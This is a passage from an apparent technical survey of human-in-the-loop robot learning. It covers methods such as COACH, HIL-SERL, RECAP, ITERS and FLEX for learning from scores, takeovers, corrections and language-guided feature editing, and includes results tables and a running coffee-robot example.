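The step was identical, but people tended to reward it as an improvement and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat a score as an estimate of the action's advantage:

advantage = value of this action − value of what the robot usually does here

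Suppose the coffee robot can take three routes with returns of 0, 6 and 10. While it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle route has an advantage of about +6, so a person would praise the robot for taking it. Once the robot nearly always takes the best route, the middle route has an advantage of about −4, and the person would complain. The best route's advantage has by then shrunk to about 0, which is why a satisfied trainer stops giving praise.

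Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one. If people's scores match the advantages, training converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant of COACH. Real trainers can't see the policy, so they have to estimate it from what the robot does.

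MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the robot chooses another 6 to 24 actions in that time. COACH therefore applies each score to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to those before them. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

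A small experiment reproduced the forgetting. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because the reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted and so lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

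(A different algorithm, also called COACH, takes a different signal. As *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes it, the person gives a +1 or −1 that shifts the robot's action up or down, such as "turn more" or "turn less".)

COACH fits the way people teach better than TAMER does, but it has no reward function or prediction of the trainer's scores for a person to read. Each score updates the policy directly, so someone who wants to know what the TurtleBot has learned has to watch it or ask the trainer.

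### Pushes, takeovers and silence

Some systems respond to a push by changing only the planned trajectory, so the robot moves where the person pushed it but keeps no record of why. Losey and colleagues instead use the push to update the reward weights. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will then also move closer to a second table that nobody has corrected it on. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends this to a series of pushes, which the robot uses together to estimate the person's weights. Both reward-learning methods produce a weighted sum that a person can inspect, and a wrong guess about the reason for a push appears as a wrong weight.

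A takeover gives more information than a score because the person also shows what to do. An earlier method, DAgger, asked an expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached. This is tiring, and when driving, the expert has to give steering commands without feeling the car respond. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over and trains the policy to copy what the expert does during those takeovers.

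Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also made use of the time before and between takeovers. In their example, a driver supervises a self-driving rally car, takes over when it starts to skid off the track, and returns control after bringing it back. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats the situation just before the takeover as bad, the driver's actions as a nearly optimal way out, and whatever the car did while the driver left it alone as good enough. The car can therefore learn to stay near the middle of the track as well as to recover from the edge. In their driving experiments, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

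Treating silence as approval made this possible, but silence is only a rough sign of approval. A silent driver may find the car's behaviour tolerable but prefer a smoother line, or may simply be tired or distracted. COACH avoids this problem by leaving the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no score. SABL, another method that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, estimates how often each trainer praises or criticises, so it can count silence against an action when the trainer usually praises good ones.

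### How HIL-SERL trains a robot in an afternoon

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined demonstrations and takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL. It trains physical robot arms from camera images, without a simulator, in four steps:

1. An operator steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. Its verdict is the reward, so this is the success-only reward with a network deciding what counts as success. (Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for using the gripper.)
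2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. A learning algorithm updates the policy throughout, drawing half of its data from the human examples and half from the robot's practice. Takeovers go into both collections.

The algorithm is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. It estimates the value of each action from whether success followed and how soon, instead of simply copying the operator, so the robot can keep what works in a clumsy takeover and drop the rest. Luo and colleagues therefore warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task, which make the robot overestimate the value of the situations it was in, because the operator achieved the success.

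The researchers tested most policies in 100 trials. For comparison, they trained other policies to imitate people. Most of these used HG-DAgger with a similar number of takeovers, but for the last two tasks in the table they imitated demonstrations only:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
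| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
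| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

The robot also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, using a separate policy for each part. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, but the gap between the methods is far too large to be chance.

To find out which human input mattered, Luo and colleagues removed it from three of the tasks:

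| Human input | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot never succeeded without human input, as expected with a reward that arrives only at the end. Takeovers were essential for the two precise assembly tasks but made no difference to flipping, a fast movement that is hard to interrupt usefully.

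### Takeovers for large pretrained models

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. Robotics has since moved towards vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several methods that use takeovers to improve these models.

The company Physical Intelligence used a mixture of signals. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe its method, RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is short enough to learn by heart:

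- −1 for every step,
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt,
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Suppose it estimates that 200 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 120. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an advantage of +30. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the software labels the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy then trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the software always sets the label to "positive" to steer the policy toward the kind of action that led to faster success.

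RECAP labels every action in a takeover "positive", whatever the second network estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but concede that nobody can guarantee it. Taking over is disruptive, and even experts do it inconsistently and rarely improve subtle qualities such as speed. The researchers therefore use takeovers to fix large mistakes and leave the fine detail to the robot's own practice. Unlike RECAP, HIL-SERL evaluates the operator's actions by their results.

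Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Each of two rounds of practice at assembling boxes used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The researchers used no takeovers for folding T-shirts and shorts, yet two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number folded per hour by 50%.

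Another experiment changed only the definition of success. A T-shirt now had to end up with its collar centred and facing up, which the existing policy often got wrong from a particular starting position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This comes close to the ideal of a readable reward that people correct, because a person can state the change in one sentence and the behaviour follows. But that sentence describes only the required result, not how the robot learned to turn the collar over.

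### Practising only the weak points

Long tasks often fail because of one or two difficult stages. If three stages succeed 95%, 95% and 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 45% of the time. Perfecting the first two stages would raise this only to 50%, but improving the third to 95% would raise it to about 86%. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called PARTS, which leaves a pretrained model unchanged and trains small additional policies for the weak stages.

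People first watch the robot fail and decide which stages need work. The cause can lie earlier than the visible failure, as when the robot fails to insert an earbud because it is holding the charging case at a bad angle. For each weak stage, a person writes a "contract" that specifies the situations in which the stage begins, what counts as success, and which movements the new policy may adjust and by how much. Coding agents then write programs that switch the new policy on, check for success and reset the scene. People review the programs' decisions on labelled examples, and the agents revise the code.

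Each new policy adds adjustments to the pretrained model's movements and earns a reward when its stage succeeds. When sorting LEGO bricks, the robot often failed to close its gripper far enough because the pretrained model had practised on larger bricks. Correcting only the gripper raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes of practice. Success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes, and success at the earbud task quadrupled. The average across the earbud and LEGO tasks, both performed on the two-armed robot, rose from 32% to 61%. These figures come from 20 attempts per task.

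PARTS did better than three other methods given the same amount of practice. But Su and colleagues allowed none of the methods any corrective takeovers, which one of the three normally uses, so the comparison does not show that takeovers are unnecessary. People also still have to check the program's verdicts, because a seated earbud looks much like one resting on the case, and they have to pull seated earbuds out again and pick up any that fall on the floor.

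The contract is easier to learn from than a record of takeovers. Anyone who reads the LEGO contract knows that practice has changed only the gripper, even though a neural network policy controls the change. The contract's limits also apply however the training goes.

### The cost of attention

Takeovers require someone to watch the robot even when nothing is wrong. If the robot asked for help at the right moments, that person could do other work. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) proposes a rule called SPARQ, under which the robot asks only when its progress has reversed or stalled for a set number of steps. The robot can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one.

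They tested it on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube, with an idealised expert to answer the questions:

| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ needed half as much help as constant asking, but so did asking at random, which also had a slightly higher return. The experiment supports asking less often, but gives no evidence that stalled progress is the right moment to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika say the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time, and they expect asking when progress stalls to matter more in harder tasks. They also note that SPARQ's questions came at a steadier rate, which may be less tiring.

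There is also a case for letting the person choose when to take over. Spencer and colleagues argue that scattered requests to take control are more burdensome than an uninterrupted stretch of control, and that switching back and forth can make a vehicle unstable. Their own approach still requires the person to be alert, but less so.

Another limit of SPARQ's rule is that it can detect only failures that affect its measure of progress, which is either the return or the distance to the cube. If a coffee robot's reward had no penalty for passing the laptop, the robot would get steadily better at the direct route and never ask about it. The person would discover the problem only by watching the robot or reading the reward function.

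### Involving people without informing them

Human involvement can make a robot much more effective. In HIL-SERL, it raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The system produces one network that recognises success, another that estimates values and a third that chooses actions, along with recordings of the takeovers, but it does not give the operator a description of what the robot learned.

One of Luo and colleagues' robots sometimes lets go of a USB connector and picks it up again when its grip is too poor for the connector to fit the slot. The researchers attribute this to the robot's own exploration. The reward depends only on whether the connector is in the slot, apart from the small penalty for using the gripper. Someone who read that reward might even expect the robot to avoid a second grasp because of the penalty.

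Recordings of takeovers show what the operator did but not why. Suppose an operator steers the coffee arm away as it passes the laptop. The operator may have been worried about the laptop, the person sitting behind it or the speed of the arm. All three explanations fit the recording, and the robot may learn to avoid that part of the table without learning any of these reasons. If so, it will stop working well when someone moves the laptop.

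Researchers can reconstruct part of the account afterwards. For the memory card task, Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper had been and where a small change in its movement would most reduce the expected chance of success. The maps showed a funnel narrowing towards the slot, which shows where precision matters. Amin and colleagues plotted their estimate of the remaining steps alongside a video, and the line drops when the robot makes a mistake. These pictures show where or when something matters, but the viewer still has to work out why. The funnel was also easy to draw because the task depends mostly on position.

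Studies of takeovers seldom check whether people understand what the robot has learned. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks, measures the robot's success without help, the amount of human intervention and the efficiency of the robot's movements. A robot could do well on all three measures even if its operator did not know what it responds to. For each phase of development, Retzlaff and colleagues list what people do and, separately, what explanations they need. During learning, people give feedback, advice and demonstrations, and they need explanations that an expert in the task, rather than in machine learning, can follow.

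A defender of takeovers could reply that people also get to know a robot by supervising it. An operator who has rescued an arm fifty times knows where it gets stuck, perhaps better than someone who has read its reward function. Some evidence supports this. Thomaz and colleagues' participants noticed that clicking on objects had no effect and stopped doing it. Many also worked out that the robot improved in jumps, typically after a restart, and they gave more scores once they saw that scoring helped. PARTS starts from people's knowledge of where the robot fails, and practice on the stages they chose helped.

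Operators do gain this knowledge, but it is narrower than the reply suggests. Thomaz and colleagues' participants learned how the robot responded to teaching, not what it would do in a new kitchen. The operator's experience also goes out of date. In HIL-SERL, takeovers become rarer until they stop, so most of the failures the operator has seen came from earlier policies rather than the one that is deployed. MacGlashan and colleagues list the difference between the policy people imagine and the robot's actual policy as a question for future research. Other people also can't use what the operator knows unless someone writes it down, as the people who write PARTS contracts do.

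### Feedback that comes with a reason

A person can also write down the reason at the moment of giving feedback. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a method called ITERS around this idea. It starts with a reward that may be wrong and repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent trains for a while, and the person sees its ten best attempts according to the current reward.
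2. The person marks the start and end of any unwanted stretch of behaviour and gives a reason. It can be a feature, such as the car's speed, an action, such as turning, or a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The software makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the person named and randomises everything else.
4. A neural network learns from these variations to recognise the unwanted behaviour, and further training penalises it.

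Showing the best attempts makes sense, because behaviour that scores well but looks wrong points directly to a fault in the reward. The network can then learn more from each mark if the operator gives a reason. If the operator of the coffee arm marks a stretch and names the distance to the laptop as the reason, the software can vary the arm's speed and the person's position to teach the network that neither matters. After a takeover without a reason, the problem could have been the distance, the speed or the person's position.

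Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three simulated tasks, none of them with a robot arm. Each began with a reward that left something out, and a program played the part of the user:

| Task | What the reward left out | Reason given | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a grid | a cost for turning | the action of turning | 3 |
| Drive on a motorway | a penalty for frequent lane changes | the car's sideways position | 123.33 |
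| Manage stock | the cost of deliveries | more than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

In the first task, the agent lost a point for each step forward but none for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached the goal. Three marks were enough to correct it. The motorway task needed far more because cars can change lanes in many ways. In all three tasks, the agent learned to behave much like one trained on the true reward, provided the researchers chose a suitable penalty strength. A penalty that was too weak did not correct the behaviour in time. On the grid, the strongest penalty slowed learning, possibly because it discouraged good actions too.

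The simulated user always named the real cause, so the results show only that the method works when the reasons are correct. A person might mark a lane change and blame the car's sideways position, when the real worry was how close it came to another vehicle. The software would then randomise the distances to other vehicles and teach the network to ignore them. A colleague could still notice the mistake, because the reason is recorded. Gajcin and colleagues have not tested ITERS with real users and name this as a next step.

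However, ITERS does not preserve the user's reason in the reward. The penalty comes from a neural network, so a person who reads the final reward sees the original formula plus the output of a network they can't interpret. The stock task doesn't need a network, because the user's rule about five orders a week is already precise. A designer could add it to the reward as a readable term with its own weight. A reason such as "sideways position" is only part of a rule, because it doesn't specify how many lane changes are too many. A small reward tree could learn that limit and remain readable.

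Each of these reasons must also refer to something the robot measures. An operator can give the laptop as a reason only if the robot's list of features includes the distance to it.

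## Agreeing on which features the reward should contain

If the coffee robot's list of features leaves out the distance to the laptop, no set of weights can make the robot keep the coffee away from the laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them.

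*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which presents a system called FLEX, describes three ways in which a feature list can be wrong. In the coffee task they might look like this:

| Fault | Features on the list | What the person wants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | time, height | avoid the laptop | no weights can express it |
| Too long | time, distance to laptop, distance to bowl | avoid the laptop | the robot may learn to seek out the bowl |
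| Wrong level of generality | time, distance to laptop | avoid all electronics | the robot carries coffee over a phone |

An extra feature can do harm because a few demonstrations rarely show that the robot should give it a weight of zero. Suppose the bowl always stands on the opposite side of the table from the laptop. Every path that avoids the laptop then passes near the bowl, so "go near the bowl" explains the demonstrations as well as "avoid the laptop" does. If someone later puts the bowl next to the laptop, the robot may carry the coffee straight towards both.

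The right level of generality for a feature is also hard to infer. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps coffee away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person was concerned about liquid near anything that water could damage. A feature can also be too general, since a robot that avoids all electronics could never fetch coffee from a coffee machine.

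### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot with an incomplete list of features has to interpret what people do using only the features it has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup upright, when the only feature on the robot's list is height above the table. The pushes also change the cup's height, so a standard learner keeps adjusting the weight on height, and the arm's path begins to oscillate.

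Their remedy is to estimate β, the person's rationality, instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's input looks irrational under every possible set of weights, the list is probably missing a feature. For a push, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. The estimate is low when much of the effort achieved nothing that the features can measure.

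Suppose the robot measures only height, and lowering the cup to a certain point takes 3 units of downward force. One person pushes down with 3 units and drifts sideways with 1. The squared force is 10 for this push and 9 for the gentlest push that lowers the cup equally far, a difference of 1. Another person pushes down with 3 units and sideways with 4, so the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and the estimate of β is one sixteenth as large. The second person was probably trying to change something the robot doesn't measure.

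The researchers first tried the idea on demonstrations from 12 people. When people kept a cup away from a laptop, a feature on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced the right weights with high confidence. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature not on the list, confidence was low for every set of weights. From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. The check can therefore fail to detect a missing feature when a listed feature also fits the demonstrations.

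In a later study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it. A robot with the check made smaller errors than a standard learner when the relevant feature was missing, and did equally well when it was present. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task their way. Ignoring a push prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it leaves the original problem, such as a tilted cup, uncorrected.

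### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, added a way for the robot to learn a missing feature. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for "feature traces". To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

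The person doesn't have to supply numbers, because the order of the states is enough. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 31 states provides 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. Further comparisons train it to give all traces roughly the same starting value and roughly the same final value. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the earlier push, which it could not explain, to set the new weight.

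On a real arm, an expert could teach the distance to the table or to the laptop with only four traces. It took more traces to teach a more complicated feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features to a simulated arm, giving ten traces for each. Their features had much smaller errors than random ones and were not significantly worse than those an expert taught in the same simulator. When one of these features was added to a list missing only that feature, the resulting reward was more accurate than a neural network trained on an expert's demonstrations with the real arm.

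That advantage disappeared in the 2022 study, when Bobu and colleagues used the same people's traces to build whole rewards from one, two or three taught features. They suggest the features were too noisy to combine well, partly because participants had to use a mouse to move a robot arm in three dimensions. Features taught by experts did not have this problem.

All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who dislikes what a robot is doing would first have to work out which feature is missing. Even then, they may be unable to teach it. The researchers give the example of comfort, which is so abstract that people might not know where to begin a trace.

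A feature taught this way is only partly readable, because a neural network computes its value. A map of the feature's values over the table can still show whether the feature covers the right area. Participants who saw such maps became more confident that they had taught the robot well.

### Neglected or unimportant

A complete list doesn't guarantee the right weights, because people may neglect some features while they demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this problem with Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method that asks for new demonstrations. They published it in May, five months before their system that asks for comparisons about neglected features.

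The usual noisily rational model has one β for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₙθₙφₙ)

The weight θ measures how much the person cares about a feature, and β measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The person's behavior depends only on the product of θ and β. This product is 6 × 0 = 0 for a demonstrator who gives the laptop a weight of 6 but pays it no attention, and 0 × 1 = 0 for one who is fully attentive but doesn't care about the laptop. Both people would produce the same mixture of trajectories, so collecting more demonstrations under the same conditions cannot distinguish them.

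Demonstrations show which features are in doubt, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are controlling it. Suppose five demonstrations pass the laptop at distances of 10, 45, 20, 60 and 35 cm, while the tilt of the cup stays between 1° and 3°. The distance has a standard deviation of about 20 cm, which suggests the demonstrator was not controlling it.

Whether a 20 cm spread is large depends on the task, so the method compares it with the spreads produced by simulated demonstrators, some of whom attend to the laptop and some of whom ignore it. If a spread like this were eight times as common among those who ignore the laptop, and both explanations were equally likely at the start, there would be an 89% chance that the real demonstrator had not been controlling the distance.

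The method makes this calculation for every combination of features and picks the most probable one. Four features have 16 combinations and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot then names the features in doubt and asks the person to focus on them in further demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it assumes high attention to the named features in the new demonstrations and low attention to them in the old ones. For all other features it assumes the reverse.

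In simulation, up to five of these targeted demonstrations improved the reward more than demonstrations about randomly chosen features did. Ignoring a feature did not always do much harm, though. The robot still did well when the demonstrator ignored height, because paths that were good for the other three features tended to stay close to the table.

### What naming the feature achieved

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to a person and the distance to a laptop, under each of three conditions. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how the learned reward changed:

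| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |

The score compares the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest with the full range of test trajectories, so a change of 0.021 is about 2% of that range. In the two conditions without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse.

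The researchers had chosen the feature in advance, so the explanation always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether people teach better when they know which feature is in doubt, not whether the robot can find the right feature from real people's demonstrations.

Much of the improvement came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the ones that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But a robot can justify that weighting only after an explanation, because without one it doesn't know what the person was paying attention to.

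The explanation did change what people attended to. Nearly everyone who heard it reported emphasising the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. Even so, participants did not find explanations less tiring. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred watching said it was easier to correct a path they could see.

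People also interpreted the explanation differently. When the robot reported uncertainty about the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the standard deviation was more than twice as large as with no guidance. A phrase such as "distance to the laptop" identifies the feature but doesn't specify what information the robot needs about it.

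The study could not show whether the method distinguishes features people overlook from features they don't care about, because the researchers told every participant that all four aims mattered. They suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. A person who said no would not need to give demonstrations for that feature.

### Correcting the list in words

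Words can also change the list itself. Three earlier methods used language models to deal with one fault each:

- Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, had a language model propose features that were missing. Their method, ALGAE, alternates between adding features to explain the demonstrations and learning the weights, with no human help in defining the features.
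- *Masked IRL* (2025) deals with lists that are too long. A language model reads an instruction alongside the demonstrations and marks the irrelevant parts of the robot's state, and training then discourages the reward from depending on them.
- GIFT deals with generality. A language model infers the purpose of the demonstrations and matches new objects to familiar ones that serve the same purpose. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, it treats modelling clay like the paintbrush in the demonstrations.

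GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged, so a person could read the same formula before and after the robot encounters the clay. But to know what the robot will do with the clay, they would also have to check what the language model matched it to.

FLEX combines all three kinds of edit. A person watches the robot and says what is wrong, and a language model revises the list in a fixed order:

1. **Add.** The model decides whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it names a new feature and writes code to calculate it.
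2. **Generalise.** It infers the reason for the complaint and broadens any feature that is too narrow for that reason.
3. **Mask.** It considers each feature in turn and removes those that the reward does not need.

For example, a robot in a simulated kitchen starts with two features, its distance to the goal and its distance to a fridge. The person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The first step adds the distance to the stove, the second broadens this feature to cover all heat sources, including a kettle, and the third removes the distance to the fridge. Demonstrations then set the weights on the remaining features.

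The researchers tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios on a small grid, each of which needed a different combination of edits. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes features, and with "unstructured" editing, in which the language model rewrites the whole list in one go. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Edits needed | ALGAE (add only) | Remove only | Unstructured | FLEX |
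|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Unstructured editing was erratic, scoring 0.99 when the list needed two kinds of edit but only 0.64 when it needed a single new feature. The comparison with unstructured editing is the most informative, since the methods limited to one operation were bound to struggle in scenarios designed to need others. All the methods used GPT-4o, and a current model might need less structure to do the same job.

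The researchers also ran each operation separately 105 times. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%, either by making the wrong edit or by acting when it should not have. Every correction passes through all three operations, so if their errors were independent, about one correction in six would leave a mistake in the list, and people would have good reason to check it.

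### When good behaviour hides a wrong feature

In a second test, corrections built up over five stages while the objects on a simulated table changed. In the coffee version, the person wants to protect all electronics:

| Stage | What is on the table | What the person says | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a bowl | go near the bowl (a mistake) | adds closeness to the bowl |
| 2 | a bowl and a laptop | don't spill on the laptop | adds distance to the laptop |
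| 3 | the bowl overlaps the laptop | ignore the bowl | removes the bowl |
| 4 | a phone overlaps the laptop | good | none |
| 5 | a phone but no laptop | don't spill on the phone either | broadens "laptop" to "electronics" |

At stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop beside it. It makes no mistakes, so the person has nothing to correct. At stage 5, the laptop is gone and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Someone reading the list of features at stage 4 could have seen that it mentioned only the laptop.

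FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its high scores through all five stages, here and in similar tasks with a lit candle and a bowling ball. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they added irrelevant features or failed to broaden narrow ones.

Twelve people tried these sequences with FLEX, ALGAE and the remove-only method. They typed their corrections and watched the results in simulation, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they wanted. They also rated it higher than ALGAE for doing the task well and avoiding unintended changes, but ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, and FLEX learned the intended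 reward by the end of the sequence.

The study supports correcting features in ordinary language, but it provides little evidence about whether people and robots agreed on the list of features. Participants could replay the robot's current path next to the ideal one and type a comment, so they were judging the robot by its behaviour, which is what misleads people at stage 4. FLEX also ignores any information about weights. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can check that the laptop is on the list, but only new demonstrations can increase the laptop's weight.

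### Moving the objects instead of the robot

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a cup beside it, and its path gets longer. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the robot's path fixed and letting the person move the objects until that path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot's motion and its distance to the cup stay the same, so they can't be the reason for the edit.

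Their system, FERRET, builds on feature traces. It describes each object by its position relative to the gripper. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the left therefore changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, but it doesn't change the gripper's position relative to the cup. The researchers made the edits in extended reality, where a user can safely move virtual objects and change their properties, such as by filling an empty cup.

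In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to an irrelevant cup. None of the models learned from robot corrections that only the laptop mattered. They all learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been. When the laptop was moved in the traces instead, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. Two others, which were more flexible and had to learn the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area.

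In another test, the preference was for the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not a closed one. Here the researchers moved the robot and labelled the closed-cup traces "no preference". The original method for learning from traces could not represent the difference because it receives no information about whether the cup is open. The two flexible models came close to zero error for the closed cup, although they had done worse in the previous test.

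An edit shows which object matters but not why. Someone who moves a laptop out of the way may be worried about electronics, hot surfaces or other people's property, so it is unclear how general the feature should be. Ngui and colleagues had to specify attributes such as "open", "fragile" and "hot" by hand. They made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied which objects ordinary users would choose to move.

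### A bowl that matters to one person

In all these studies, the researchers decided what the person was supposed to want. We have to infer how the methods would handle an unusual preference by looking at how they work. Suppose a user wants the robot to keep coffee away from one wooden bowl, a family heirloom, but doesn't mind coffee near the other dishes.

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying would probably never ask about the bowl. Its language model keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause problems, and discards unclear cases. A bowl was one of the irrelevant objects Merker and colleagues used to test this filter. The filter assumes that everyone cares about the same things, which spares most people pointless questions.

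With FLEX, the user could mention the bowl, and the first step should add it. The second step might then generalise too far, because it uses a list of each object's properties. The bowl in the coffee task is listed as "wooden", "lightweight", "round" and "dishware", but not as an heirloom, so the robot might start to avoid every wooden object. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A user who saw "distance to wooden objects" in the revised feature list could object immediately, but one who only watched the robot might not notice the problem until it made a detour around a wooden spoon.

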